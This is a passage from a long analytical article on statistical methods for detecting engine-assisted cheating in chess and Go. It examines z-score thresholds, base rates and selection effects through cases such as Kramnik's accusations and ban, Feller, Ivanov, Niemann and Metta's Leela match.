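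The percentages in the table above change if an investigator examines the same player in more than one way. FIDE's presumption can rest on a single game, a series of games or a series of tournaments, so an investigator could try 20 different selections from one player's games and report the highest score. If the selections barely overlap, the chance that an honest player reaches 5 at least once rises from 1 in 3.5 million to about 1 in 175,000. Among in-person players who score that high, the percentage of cheats falls from 99.7% to about 95%. FIDE could avoid this problem by requiring investigators to choose the games before they see the score, but its regulations do not. Examining more players does not by itself change the percentages, because a larger group contains more cheats as well as more honest outliers.

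The lower threshold of 2.50 makes sense only if something other than the score has already singled out the player. About one honest result in 161 is that high, which means roughly 620 honest players a year, so the threshold would be useless for screening. But an arbiter who finds a phone hidden in a player's shoe might think there is a 50% chance that the player cheated. If a cheat would certainly score at least 2.50, such a score raises that probability to 99.4%. The arbiter would need to start at about 38% to reach 99%.

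However, the other evidence must be independent of the score. Physical evidence such as a phone is independent, but a grandmaster's opinion that the moves look like an engine's is partly another assessment of the same moves. Treating that opinion as independent of the z-score would count some of the evidence twice.

### Nakamura's 45.5 out of 46

Game results are easy to misread in the same ways as moves. Nakamura scored 45 wins and a draw in online blitz (very fast chess), and how surprising that is depends mainly on the strength of his opponents. The next table shows how often a player would win at least 45 of 46 games if every game were independent. The rating leads over opponents come from the Elo formula and ignore draws.

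| Chance of winning each game | Approximate rating lead | Chance of 45 or more wins in 46 games | Expected number in 1,000 separate sets of 46 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 240 | 1 in 2,300 | 0.4 |
| 85% | 300 | 1 in 190 | 5 |
| 90% | 380 | 1 in 21 | 48 |
| 95% | 510 | 1 in 3 | 320 |

In a set of games chosen beforehand, such a streak would be remarkable against opponents 240 points weaker but routine against opponents 510 points weaker. The last column accounts for the look-elsewhere effect, which is the greater chance of finding a streak somewhere in a large number of games, for someone who has played 46,000 games online. Even with an 80% chance of winning each game, he would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one such streak, and a higher chance if the streak could start at any game.

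Polson and Sokolov, writing with Shiva Maharaj, answered Kramnik with Bayes' rule, which combines the evidence with a prior, meaning a probability of cheating assigned before considering that evidence:

odds of cheating after the streak = odds before × (chance of the streak if he cheated / chance if he did not)

Their 99.6% probability that Nakamura was innocent, which uses a prior based on Anand's assessment, means odds of about 249 to 1 in his favour. Various inputs can produce this figure. For example, the prior probability of cheating could be 1 in 10,000, if an honest Nakamura would achieve the streak one time in 40 and a cheat would achieve it every time.

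If the prior is instead Regan's lower estimate for online cheating, 1 in 100, and the other inputs are unchanged, the probability of innocence is only 71%. With his higher estimate, 1 in 50, it is 55%. But those rates describe online players in general, and Nakamura's prior should be much lower because he has been among the world's best in person for many years and needs no engine to beat much weaker opponents. The prior should also be the probability that he cheated in these particular games, which is lower than the probability that he ever cheated online.

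The assumed chance that a cheat would produce such a streak matters just as much, because a sensible cheat might lose occasionally to avoid attention. If that chance is only one in ten, the probability of innocence in the 1-in-100 example rises from 71% to 96%. So Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov were right that rarity alone cannot establish guilt, but their 99.6% is only as reliable as the prior and the two probabilities used to calculate it.

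They also criticised Nakamura for replying that Kramnik was cherry-picking. In their view, this reply violates the likelihood principle, which holds that evidence matters only through how probable each hypothesis makes the observed data. This criticism is weaker than their main argument. If Kramnik chose the streak after looking through a long record, the observed data are the whole record, and a hypothesis of cheating also has to explain the stretches in which Nakamura lost games. Nakamura's objection is therefore compatible with the likelihood principle if the analyst counts all the games.

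Later analyses used more of the evidence. The Fair Play Commission asked for an expert review, which the FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission summarised in its ruling. The economist and grandmaster David Smerdon applied Kramnik's own parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com, the largest chess site, and found streaks like these "entirely consistent with normal statistical variations". Regan and Sonas endorsed an earlier analysis by the statistician Jeffrey Rosenthal against Kramnik's criticisms. Regan also examined Nakamura's moves in Titled Tuesday, a weekly blitz event on Chess.com, and found no evidence of cheating. His analysis does not rule out occasional help, but it is better evidence than the streak because it is based on Nakamura's moves and not only on his results.

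### Kramnik's public accusations

Nakamura was one of many players Kramnik named. In 2006 Danailov had accused Kramnik himself on the basis of a match rate. From September 2023 Kramnik published statistics about other players on social media, focusing on Titled Tuesday, which he sometimes called "Cheating Tuesdays". In May 2024 he listed twelve leading players under the heading "2024 all Cheating Tuesdays" and added "Enjoy". According to the Fair Play Commission, he also targeted children as young as ten.

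The American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, a popular teacher and streamer, became a particular target. Kramnik asked publicly whether Chess.com had allowed Naroditsky to use an engine and suggested that one had been running on his second monitor. Naroditsky denied cheating, and Regan found no evidence of it in his Titled Tuesday games. In his last livestream, Naroditsky said that people now assumed the worst whenever he did well.

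Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29. ABC News' *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating* (2026) cites a toxicology report that attributes his death to an abnormal heartbeat caused by an accidental overdose. The Fair Play Commission mentioned his death without suggesting that Kramnik caused it, and Kramnik denied any connection.

The Czech grandmaster David Navara told FIDE that the accusations had disrupted his sleep and concentration. He also reported panic attacks, a rapid loss of 68 rating points and suicidal thoughts in June 2024. Kramnik replied that he had never accused Navara of cheating. He said Navara had misunderstood a post, which Kramnik had clarified publicly and in a personal letter. Kramnik later sued Navara, Chess.com and another chess site for defamation in Geneva.

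Kramnik's general defence was that he had reported anomalies and asked for investigations without accusing anyone. He said that FIDE and Chess.com had ignored his offers to cooperate and to submit his work for independent review. He also argued that he was not responsible for what other people inferred from accurate statistics, and that "Cheating Tuesdays" was a joke about the event in general. Some leading players shared his concerns about the event. Fabiano Caruana, for instance, had written that he had lost respect for it because cheating went unchecked.

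Kramnik said that his question about Naroditsky was technical. He claimed that Naroditsky had admitted running an engine but had never explained how a program on the second monitor could follow the moves on the first. Kramnik also said that Naroditsky had repeatedly insulted him, and that some of his own sharper posts were ironic replies.

Kramnik also objected that FIDE's experts had analysed winning streaks, whereas his method looked for "overperforming streaks". If that means streaks in which a player scores well above what the ratings predict, it is a better measure than a count of wins, because it accounts for opponents' strength. It would not remove the look-elsewhere effect, since someone who searches enough games will also find long runs of overperformance by honest players. Outsiders could not tell how well his method dealt with this problem, because he had not fully disclosed it.

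### The ruling of July 2026

On 3 July 2026 a three-member panel of the ethics commission upheld eight of the eleven charges against Kramnik. All three members found him guilty of cyberbullying and of failing as a role model. By two votes to one, the panel also found that he had made unjustified accusations, made reckless or manifestly unfounded accusations of cheating, failed to cooperate with investigators, psychologically abused other players and violated two rules on dignity. The panel rejected the other three charges, which concerned integrity, accountability and reputational harm, and the majority praised his offers to help FIDE fight cheating.

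The panel banned him from FIDE competitions and official chess roles for two years, with the second year suspended if he commits no further breach during a three-year probation. It also ordered twelve months of unpaid service to the chess community. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a fine of €25,000.

The panel concluded that the experts' report could not definitively prove Kramnik's statistical method unreliable. The experts had only fragments of the method to work from, partly because Kramnik had not documented it and partly because he had refused to answer questions from the investigators, whose authority he disputed. In its announcement, FIDE added that the proceedings were never intended to decide whether the method was reliable.

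The majority instead decided the case on whether the accuser had reasonable and verifiable grounds for publicly accusing a named person. It held that an accusation made without such grounds is unjustified even if it later proves true. Nobody had scientifically validated Kramnik's method, FIDE did not recognise it, and qualified experts had made substantial criticisms of it. The majority reasoned that even if his analysis justified a private inquiry, it did not justify publication. He could have used FIDE's confidential complaints procedure.

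The majority also held that general worries about online cheating are not grounds for accusing a particular player. This fits the base-rate arithmetic, because a high rate of cheating raises the prior for everyone who plays online. Distinguishing one player from another requires evidence about the individual.

All three panel members also found that a search for overperformance streaks inevitably singles out people who play long sequences of games while streaming. This is a statistical concern because of the look-elsewhere effect. People who play more games have more chances of an extreme streak, so a list of the most extreme streaks will partly be a list of the most active players. The panel noted that nobody responsible for the other detection systems in use, including Regan's, publishes results about named individuals.

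The panel's chair, Khaled Arfa, dissented on both charges about accusations. He argued that publishing statistics is not an accusation, even if it leads other people to speculate. He also thought it wrong to hold the lack of verification against Kramnik when FIDE's own experts could not refute his model. He considered the suspicions of other top players reasonable grounds for Kramnik's suspicions.

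The first argument is hard to reconcile with the cyberbullying finding, which Arfa joined and which describes "Cheating Tuesdays" as an explicit allegation of cheating. The second is stronger, because the majority did rely on criticism from experts who had seen only part of the method. But even if those experts failed to refute the method, that does not validate it. Anyone who bases an accusation on a z-score should be able to show how often the method would flag an honest player, and Kramnik had not. Other players' suspicions add little unless they rest on separate evidence.

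Kramnik rejected the ruling. World Chess quoted him as saying FIDE was penalising him for "raising legitimate concerns". A week after the decision he filed an appeal alleging repeated procedural violations (Алешин, 2026, *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ*). He also appealed to the CAS, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026 (РИА Новости, 2026, *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE*). In September he announced a separate lawsuit in Lausanne, seeking about $675,000 in damages from FIDE.

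## Chess cases that can be checked against other evidence

The panel that banned Kramnik did not have to decide whether the players he named had cheated. In a few other cases, phone records, a hidden device or a confession show what a player did, independently of his moves. These cases give some idea of how well the statistics work. They are a better test when the other evidence came first, because the statistics could then have failed to match it. If officials searched a player because of his statistical score, they were only checking someone the statistics had already picked out.

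### Sébastien Feller

The other evidence clearly came first in the case of Sébastien Feller, a 19-year-old French grandmaster who won gold on board five at the 2010 Chess Olympiad in Khanty-Mansiysk, Russia. The Week in Chess' *On cheating at chess using computers* reports that nobody at the Olympiad had suspected anything. ChessBase's *FIDE confirms sanctions in French cheating case* (2012) reproduces long extracts from the judgment, which describe how the scheme came to light.

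On 27 September, while France was playing Austria, the international master Cyril Marzolo was in Nancy visiting Joanna Pomian, vice-president of the French federation. She had lent him a phone line for work. When he left the room, she saw a text message on his phone, apparently from the French team captain, Arnaud Hauchard, asking him to send moves.

The phone bill showed that Marzolo had sent dozens of texts to Hauchard's and Feller's numbers while Feller was playing. Three of Feller's teammates said Hauchard had confessed to them. Marzolo eventually confessed too, and said he had done it for money. He had followed the games online, analysed them with engines and texted moves to Hauchard, who signalled them to Feller by where he stood in the hall. According to one teammate, the texts looked like phone numbers.

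Feller and Hauchard denied the accusations before FIDE, although French officials testified that both had confessed at a meeting in October 2010. The accused told The Independent that they were victims of a conspiracy and of jealousy within the team. One French player doubted the accusation because Feller had lost to someone rated about 2300 during the Olympiad. But Marzolo said he had sent moves during Feller's loss to Austria and that Hauchard had made mistakes relaying them, so a bad loss is weak evidence of innocence. FIDE banned Hauchard for three years, Feller for two years and nine months, and Marzolo for 18 months, half of it suspended.

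Regan became involved in February 2011, after the French federation made its accusation public. He later told FIDE, in the University at Buffalo letter *Complaint regarding FM Borislav Ivanov* (2014), that Feller's case involved two z-scores near 3.00. In a comment below Lipton's *Cheating at Chess* (2022), he wrote that 71 moves from four of Feller's nine games were enough for an early version of his model to give a combined score well above 2.50.

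This supports the model but also shows its limits. Marzolo remembered sending moves in eight of the nine games. He sent almost every move from the 12th onwards against one opponent, about ten against another and no more than five against a third. Few other cases have such a detailed account of which moves a player received. Even with so much help, Feller's scores were only about 3, and he would probably have kept his medal if Pomian had not glanced at a phone. Two independent scores of 3.00 combine to 4.24, which is still below the 5.00 that FIDE now requires for in-person games when it has no other evidence.

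### Borislav Ivanov

Suspicion of Borislav Ivanov, a Bulgarian player rated 2227, began with his results and moves. At the Zadar Open in Croatia in December 2012, he scored six points out of nine, beat four grandmasters and played at the level of someone rated 2697. Officials searched him during the tournament, and StatsChat (2013), a statistics blog, noted that there was no physical evidence of cheating.

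Bloggers were soon comparing his moves with an engine's, and one claimed a 98% match with Houdini 2. Regan ran his full test in early January 2013 and set out the results in a University at Buffalo report (2013) to the Association of Chess Professionals. Over 258 moves, Ivanov matched Rybka's first choice 69.0% of the time. How unusual that was depended on his real strength:

| Assumed rating | Expected match rate | Adjusted z-score |
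|---|---|---|
| About 2200 | 51.9% | 5.09 |
| About 2300 | 53.2% | 4.72 |
| About 2700 | 58.5% | 3.21 |

Regan's official result was 4.72, based on the rating of 2342 that Ivanov reached after the tournament. An honest player would score that high about once in 848,000 results. The bottom row assumes a strength of 2700, among the best in the world, to answer the objection that Ivanov had improved faster than his rating. Even a player that strong would match the engine that often only once in about 1,500 tournaments.

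The look-elsewhere effect is also a weak objection. Regan's comparison data contained about 34,000 tournament performances. If all the players were honest and the model were accurate, the chance of at least one performance reaching 4.72 would be about 4%.

The model's accuracy was less certain. Regan had checked it against simulated players only up to a score of 4.00, so the odds he gave for 4.72 were an extrapolation. When he repeated the test with Houdini 3, for which he had not yet calibrated the model, the score fell to 3.51. StatsChat raised a separate concern that innocent people can hardly defend themselves if officials accept accusations without physical evidence.

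Ivanov's results then varied widely. *A game of chicken* (Karaivanov, 2013) describes an 88th place in Plovdiv with a performance rating of 1970, followed by a win at a rapid tournament with a performance rating around 2700. Such swings would be expected from a weaker player who sometimes had help, but they do not prove that Ivanov had any. In May, six of his games gave scores near 3.00.

At a tournament in Blagoevgrad in October 2013, Ivanov refused to take off his shoes for an inspection and forfeited his game against the grandmaster Maxim Dlugy. Officials disqualified him from a Spanish tournament in December after he refused again. Regan's full tests of the available games from those two events gave scores only just above 2.00.

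The Bulgarian federation suspended Ivanov twice in 2013, the first time after he missed a meeting where officials planned to give him a lie detector test. It then told FIDE that it had excluded him on 8 December. *Ivanov Again Suspended by Bulgarian Chess Federation* calls the indirect evidence overwhelming but notes that both suspensions came without clear proof. Ivanov always denied cheating, and nobody found a device.

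His refusals count against him, since an innocent player could have ended the matter by removing his shoes. But they are not a fully independent check on the statistics, because officials were watching him due to the notoriety his earlier results had brought him.

### Igors Rausis

Igors Rausis, a Latvian-Czech grandmaster, had raised his rating to nearly 2700 by the age of 58, mostly by beating much weaker opponents. In July 2019, at a tournament in Strasbourg, someone photographed him in a toilet cubicle with a phone. Rausis admitted using the phone during a game and said he had played his last game of chess. FIDE banned him for six years and took away his grandmaster title.

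TIME reports that Rausis confessed when officials confronted him with Regan's data. The phone probably mattered more to the confession, but the data came first. Yuri Garrett, then secretary of FIDE's Fair Play Commission, said the commission had been following a player for months because of Regan's statistics. Regan's data had therefore worked as a screening tool, leading officials to a player who was cheating. The case does not show how many other players with similar scores were honest, or how many cheats had ordinary scores.

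### The first rulings to rely on statistics

FIDE first considered statistical evidence in a cheating judgment in 2017, when it ruled on two players together. Its ethics commission explained the ruling in *Motivation*, published in 2018.

Ivan Tetimov, a Bulgarian rated 2158, was leading a tournament in Benidorm, Spain, in 2014. During the last two hours of his ninth game, he held his left thumb over his left ear. Afterwards, he let the arbiter inspect his right ear but refused to let him inspect the left. Tetimov said he felt offended, that his chosen witness was absent and that nobody had properly explained the consequences of refusing.

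Arcangelo Ricciardi, rated 1829, was leading a tournament with a stronger field in Imperia, Italy, in 2015. He wore a thick, buttoned-up shirt in a hot room, never left his chair during play, kept a thumb under his armpit and blinked rapidly before moving. He also spent about the same time on every move in complicated positions. He set off a metal detector, and officials found a pendant connected by wires to a small box under his armpit. They suspected that the pendant held a camera and that an accomplice was sending him moves in Morse code. Ricciardi called the pendant a lucky charm, refused to let them examine it and left the tournament. He attributed his results to yoga and meditation.

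In both cases the arbiters noticed the behaviour before Regan ran his full test. He used four engines, and the official scores were those from Rybka:

| Engine | Tetimov | Ricciardi |
|---|---|---|
| Rybka 3 | 4.52 | 4.37 |
| Houdini 4 | 4.50 | 4.99 |
| Komodo 10.2 | 4.69 | 5.13 |
| Stockfish 7 | 3.00 | 4.22 |

The commission found both players guilty and banned each for two years. It thought the physical and behavioural evidence against Ricciardi was probably enough on its own, so his case is a fairly good check on the statistics. Tetimov's conviction cannot confirm the statistics, because the commission relied on Regan's score and might have acquitted him without it.

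The engines also disagreed more than the commission acknowledged when it called Tetimov's Stockfish result "slightly anomalous". An honest player reaches 3.00 about once in 741 results and 4.69 about once in 700,000, so the choice of engine changed the apparent odds roughly a thousandfold. That difference would matter a great deal if the score were the only evidence, but it did not affect the verdict here because even 3.00 exceeded the 2.75 that FIDE's guidelines then treated as strong support for other evidence.

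The commission asked a mathematician, Mark Watkins, to review Regan's method independently, and he supported it. Watkins said a player could best challenge the result with an alternative analysis, such as one using a different estimate of the player's strength. Neither player presented one or attended the hearing, so no opposing expert questioned the numbers.

### Hans Niemann and Magnus Carlsen

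The most famous dispute about cheating in chess began on 4 September 2022, when Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, beat Magnus Carlsen at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day and posted a video of a football manager saying he would be in trouble if he spoke. Niemann then admitted cheating online at 12 and again at 16, but said he had never cheated in person. On 19 September, Carlsen resigned an online game against Niemann after one move.

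A week later, Carlsen explained himself in writing, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Cheating Scandal Rocking the Chess World*. He said Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than Niemann had admitted. He found Niemann's over-the-board progress unusual, and said Niemann had not seemed tense or fully focused in critical positions while outplaying him. Carlsen added that he could not speak openly without Niemann's permission.

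These reasons were weak evidence about the game in St. Louis. Carlsen's impression of his opponent's concentration is hard to check, and his existing suspicions could have influenced it. Niemann's admitted cheating was better evidence, because someone who has cheated before is more likely to cheat again. But cheating in person, unlike cheating at home, requires a hidden device or an accomplice, and nobody found either.

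#### Regan's analysis

Regan had monitored the Sinquefield Cup daily and found nothing suspicious. He then analysed all of Niemann's games from the previous two years, in person and online. ChessBase (2022) reported on 20 September that he had found no reason to suspect Niemann of cheating in those games. Niemann's results varied about as much as Regan would expect by chance.

Regan also examined Niemann's games from the Capablanca Memorial, a tournament Niemann had won, which some amateurs considered especially damning. He found that Niemann had played about as accurately as his rating predicted, while his opponents had played less accurately than their ratings predicted. Niemann had won largely because they made mistakes.

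Others suggested that Niemann did better when organisers broadcast his games live, which could point to cheating because an accomplice elsewhere would need the broadcast to see the moves. Regan had not separated broadcast events from the rest. He replied that any bias in his data was towards broadcast games, and that the results still looked normal. That makes heavy cheating in broadcast games unlikely, but comparing the two kinds of event directly would have been a better test.

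Regan did not claim to have exonerated Niemann. He told TIME that he usually needs at least four games to find a pattern, so his method could not determine whether Niemann cheated in the single game against Carlsen. He said he could generally catch someone who cheated three times a game over nine games, but a player who cheated once or twice a game could gain an advantage undetected.

Statistical tests may miss even a player who takes three moves a game from an engine. If he already finds half of the engine's moves himself, as in the earlier example, nine games would give an average z-score of only about 1.4. The score would be higher if he asked for help only with moves he would otherwise have missed, but probably still below 3.

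A player who cheats in the same way for years can also look normal, because Regan compares a player's moves with that player's rating, and the cheat's rating will reflect the help. In Niemann's case, organisers tightened security at the Sinquefield Cup after Carlsen withdrew, and searches of him found nothing. His rating has since passed 2700 under far closer scrutiny than most players face, which would be surprising if his earlier strength had come from an engine.

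#### Chess.com's report

On 4 October, Chess.com published a 72-page report alleging that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, including games for prize money and 25 that he had streamed live. This contradicted his own account. Chess.com reached its conclusion partly because Niemann performed better when he switched to another window during his moves.

Chess.com did not allege that Niemann had cheated in person. It described his rise as "statistically extraordinary" and called for further investigation.

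This report and Regan disagreed much less than many people thought. Two weeks earlier, Regan had said that even Niemann's online play looked normal, but the two years he covered began in September 2020, after the alleged cheating had ended. The games Chess.com listed were from 2015 to 2020. Chess.com also knew when Niemann had switched windows, which a record of moves doesn't show. Regan largely endorsed the report, and Chess.com cited him in support of its conclusions about some of the games.

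Chess.com and Regan differed over Niemann's rapid improvement, which Chess.com considered suspicious in itself. Regan tested whether Niemann's moves were too good for the rating he had reached. A rapid rise is a reason to look more closely, because steady cheating could produce one. But exceptional young players also rise rapidly, and comparing Niemann with other teenagers cannot show which explanation is correct.

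#### The lawsuit and FIDE's ruling

In October 2022, Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com, Nakamura and others for at least $100 million, alleging defamation and a conspiracy to exclude him from professional chess. His lawyers cited Regan's analysis, but Regan told TIME that they had overstretched his statements to suggest that he disagreed with Chess.com.

A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2023. She rejected the antitrust claims permanently but left Niemann free to bring the defamation claims in state court. The parties settled that August. Chess.com let Niemann play on its site again and stood by its report. Carlsen acknowledged there was no determinative evidence that Niemann had cheated in their game in St. Louis, and said he was willing to play him again.

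In December 2023, FIDE's ethics commission fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing from the tournament without a valid reason, but acquitted him of making a reckless or manifestly unfounded accusation. FIDE's investigators had found no statistical evidence that Niemann cheated in person.

No court tested either analysis. There is good evidence that Niemann cheated online, including his own partial admission, but no good evidence that he cheated in person. The case provides little evidence about how well Regan's method detects occasional help, because nobody knows of any in-person help that it should have detected.

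### What online platforms can observe

A tournament arbiter can search a player, while an online platform can observe how he uses its website. Platforms combine several kinds of evidence:

- **Move quality.** They compare a player's moves with an engine's, much as Regan does.
- **Move times.** People usually play obvious moves quickly and think longer about hard ones. Someone who copies moves from an engine may take about the same time for both.
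- **The player's own history.** A sudden jump in accuracy is more suspicious than steady improvement, and so is a player who is much stronger in some games than in others.
- **Device and browser behaviour.** A site can record when a player leaves the game window, and it can link a new account to one that it has already closed.

Window switching is useful partly because it lets a platform check whether a player plays much better after leaving the game window than he does otherwise. This comparison does not depend on whether his rating is accurate. However, he may switch windows more often in certain kinds of position, or think longer on those moves, so a fair comparison has to account for the difficulty of the positions and the time he spent on them. Many people also leave the window for innocent reasons, such as answering a message, and a careful cheat can avoid switching by running the engine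 on his phone.

In 2020, Chess.com said it was closing more than 500 accounts a day for cheating, or over 180,000 a year. Most belonged to ordinary players, but the site has also closed the accounts of dozens of grandmasters. According to TIME, it had about 20 people working on fair play in 2022, too few to examine every account in depth. Even if 99% of the closures were correct, about 1,800 a year would be mistaken.

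The number of closed accounts does not measure how many people cheat. It rises when a platform gains users, improves its detection or lowers its threshold for closing accounts, and one cheat can open several accounts.

### What confessions validate

Platforms often cite confessions as proof that their methods work. Chess.com said in its report on Niemann that four of the world's top 100 players had confessed to cheating on its site. If a player confesses after a platform accuses him, the confession is good evidence that the accusation was correct, especially if it includes details the platform had not given him.

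But some players have a reason to confess even if they are innocent. Chess.com has allowed players who admit cheating to return with a new account, while those who maintain their innocence may stay banned. For a professional who needs access to online prize events, a false confession could do less harm than a continued ban. Marzolo also received a lighter penalty for confessing, but his account is much more reliable because the phone bill and other witnesses supported it.

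Denials also do little to distinguish cheats from honest players with unusual games, since both have reason to deny cheating. TIME describes a video call in which Regan told a European grandmaster that either he had cheated or his games were an unprecedented exception to the model. The player denied cheating, and Regan passed his conclusions on to the website anyway.

Confessions also come almost entirely from people who have been caught or accused. If 90% of accused players confess truthfully, at least 90% of the accusations were correct. But nobody can tell from the confessions whether the platform caught most of the cheats on its site or only one in twenty.

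### Secret methods and published code

Chess.com keeps the details of its detection system secret. Lichess, a free, non-profit chess site, publishes the code of its two main systems, Irwin and Kaladin. Both use neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. Irwin examines the moves and move times in individual games, while Kaladin uses broader statistics about a player. Lichess says human moderators review the cases.

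The case for keeping detection rules secret is that a cheat who knew them could stop just short of triggering them. If he knew that a site flagged players who took between five and seven seconds for every move, he would vary his timing. If the code were published, he could run it on his own games and adjust his cheating until the score looked normal. The Russian grandmaster Evgeny Gleizerov has argued that algorithms already catch crude cheats but help clever ones hide.

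Because Chess.com keeps its detection method secret, nobody outside the company can confirm how often it accuses honest players, and banned players cannot check the calculation used against them. Danny Rensch, its chief chess officer, told TIME that its system was "by far the best in the world". That may be true, since Chess.com has a full-time staff and far more data than Regan, but outsiders have to trust the company on this.

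Lichess's openness lets outsiders look for design faults. One possible fault is that a system trained on accounts the site has already banned can reinforce past mistakes. If moderators wrongly ban a number of fast-improving teenagers, the next version learns to flag more of them and then appears accurate because it agrees with the earlier bans. Lichess also publishes its games and marks accounts that have broken its rules, so anyone can train a similar system and see whether it reproduces the bans.

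Reproducing the bans with the published code does not show that they were correct, because neither Lichess nor its critics know for certain which players cheated.

Regan has published the main formulas of his method but not the program. The complete detection method has not gone through formal peer review, although the statistician Richard Smith told TIME that he considers the approach sound. FIDE's use of Watkins as a reviewer is better than no outside check, but reviewing a method is different from measuring its error rates.

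A chess platform could measure how often it flags honest players and how often it misses cheats without revealing its code. Independent researchers could recruit and supervise players, give some of them engine moves, and submit all the games under ordinary-looking accounts. Only the researchers would know who had received help. The public would learn both rates, while the platform could keep its thresholds and browser signals secret. This seems the best available compromise because it tests the results directly and gives cheats little to exploit.

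### Who is missing from the case records

The known cases are a poor sample of all cheating because they leave out players who cheat carefully and never get caught. Fabiano Caruana said on a podcast that he takes Regan's calculations with "a large grain of salt" because he knew of a cheat they had missed. Regan replied that Caruana was wrong to say the test had exonerated the player. In Regan's view, evidence can make cheating fairly likely and still fall short of what officials need to act. Either way, the player is not recorded as a proven cheat.

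Statistics also influence who gets caught. FIDE uses screening scores to tell arbiters which players to watch discreetly. Suppose 1,000 players cheat in a year and 100 of them have high screening scores. Arbiters watch those 100 closely and catch half, but catch only 1% of the other 900. The records will then contain 59 proven cheats, 50 of them with high scores. Anyone judging screening by those records would conclude that it identifies 85% of cheats, when it identifies 10%.

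Accusations by other players cause a similar problem. In *Thirteen Sigma* (2013), Regan described the stress of having his statistics as the only regular evidence in several unresolved cases that all began with players' accusations. If the players were suspicious because someone's moves looked like an engine's, a high score is partly the same evidence that led to the test.

The choice of games can also exaggerate a score. In spring 2013, a player for a German club faced cheating accusations over his games in two events, with no physical evidence. Regan (2013), in *Report of Tests on the 2012-13 SBL and 2013 Neckar Open*, gave a score of 2.82 for the seven league games under suspicion, based on the player's average error. Adding two earlier league games that nobody had complained about lowered the score to 2.39, which raised the chance of an honest player scoring that high from 1 in 416 to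 about 1 in 120.

Regan advised the club that if there had been only one such event, it should ignore odds as high as 1,500 to 1 unless it had independent evidence. He found two events close together more worrying and thought the results were cause for concern, but he gave no final opinion on how to weigh them.

Cases that begin by chance, as Feller's did, are less affected by this selection. Such cases are rare, however, and still overrepresent careless cheats. Officials could get a fairer sample by searching players at random and then checking how many of the cheats they caught had high scores. But if Regan's estimate of in-person cheating is right, they would have to search between 5,000 and 10,000 players to find one cheat, and they would still miss anyone whose accomplice carried the device.

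## Disputed cases in Go

Regan's model works with chess evaluations and ratings, so Go officials could not adopt it unchanged when engines became strong enough to help good players. In an early dispute in 2018, officials of a European league relied on a match rate, as Danailov had done in 2006.

### How Go differs from chess

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. The first move has 361 options, compared with 20 in chess, and for much of the game several moves are almost equally good. An engine's first choice among them can depend on how long it searches. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *Derived metrics for the game of Go*, measured this with KataGo, an engine far stronger than any human. KataGo's neural network ranks the possible moves before any search, and a search then explores where they lead. In four complete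 games, the search kept the network's first choice in only 53% to 64% of positions, depending on the game and the network version. Someone who copied the network's first choices would therefore disagree with the engine's final ones about four times in ten.

That should lower match rates, but Go also has long runs of moves that nearly all experienced players would play the same way, which should raise them. Match rates from chess are therefore a poor guide to an honest Go player's rate.

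Early Go engines evaluated moves only by the probability of winning, while later ones such as KataGo also estimate the final margin in points.

### Carlo Metta's 98% match

In November 2017 Carlo Metta of Italy beat Reem Ben David of Israel in the top division of the Pandanet Go European Team Championship, an online league for national teams. Both held the amateur rank of 4 dan, on a scale where 7 dan is near the top. The Israeli team protested. According to Pandanet's *Decision*, the league referee ruled in March 2018 that Metta had used the Go program Leela. Metta forfeited all his games that season and was banned for that season and the next.

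The league manager, Jonas Egeberg, explained the method in a post that players then debated in a 720-post forum thread, *Decision* (2018). With help from other strong players, he had examined moves 50 to 150 of several games that Metta had recently played in person. A move counted as similar if it was among Leela's top three choices and its estimated chance of winning was within 5 percentage points of the best move's. In the in-person games, 70–80% of Metta's moves were similar. Against Ben David, 49 of 50 moves (98%) were similar, and the other was Leela's fourth choice.

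How unusual this was depends heavily on the match rate an honest player would have had in the same game. Several players in the thread estimated the odds by treating each move as an independent draw. The table uses the same method to show the odds of a score of at least 49, and the number of such scores expected among the 360 individual performances in a season of 180 games.

| Honest match rate | Chance of at least 49 matches in 50 | Expected number per season |
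|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 2.5 million | 0.0001 |
| 80% | 1 in 5,200 | 0.07 |
| 89% | 1 in 47 | 7.6 |

The 89% is how often an ordinary opponent matched Leela during a stretch of another league game. Using it as the honest rate is generous to Metta, since a player can easily exceed his usual rate for a few dozen moves. But a fixed rate of 80% is too harsh, because some games are simpler than others. Suppose honest players match 90% of the time in one game out of ten and 79% in the rest. Their average is still 80%, but the chance of at least 49 matches rises to about 1 in 290, so we would expect roughly one such score a season in the league without any cheating.

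The league examined this game because Metta's opponents were already suspicious, so the odds for a randomly chosen game are misleading.

### Other games from the same season

In *Decision*, a British 4-dan who posts as Uberdude applied the league's measure to two of Metta's earlier wins that season and to one of his own games. He also counted the moves that matched Leela's first choice alone.

| Game | Winner, top three | Loser, top three | Winner, first choice | Loser, first choice |
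|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metta beat Ben David (4 dan) | 98% | 80% | 72% | 54% |
| Metta beat Andrey Kulkov (6 dan) | 86% | 80% | 62% | 68% |
| Metta beat Dragos Bajenaru (6 dan) | 78% | 74% | 60% | 50% |
| Uberdude beat a 3-dan | 80% | 88% | 54% | 62% |

In the two wins over 6-dans, Metta matched 82 moves out of 100 and his opponents matched 77, a difference that chance could easily explain. The 3-dan who lost to Uberdude matched more often than Metta did in either game. If the match rate is a good sign of cheating, Metta beat two much stronger players unaided and then used Leela against someone of his own rank. That would be odd but possible, since a player may cheat in one game and not in another, or use an engine too rarely to affect the match rate.

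Uberdude calculated that Metta had played at a rating of 2629 over seven games, 248 points above his rating at the start of the season. But one of Uberdude's teammates had played 214 points above his own rating in four games, and nobody had accused him.

Metta's game against Ben David remained an outlier as the comparison grew. By April, Uberdude had 24 data points, and *Decision* records that Metta's performance in that game was the highest on both measures. This justifies a closer look, but one of the 24 had to be the highest, and the league had singled out this game before anyone collected the other data points.

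### Forced sequences and the choice of moves

In *Decision*, Bartleby, a strong chess player, at first thought 98% was very high. He then ran five of his own chess games from 1992 through the engine Houdini. His moves were among its top three choices between 65% and 87.5% of the time. These rates were higher than he had expected, and he began to doubt that the measure was a strong indicator.

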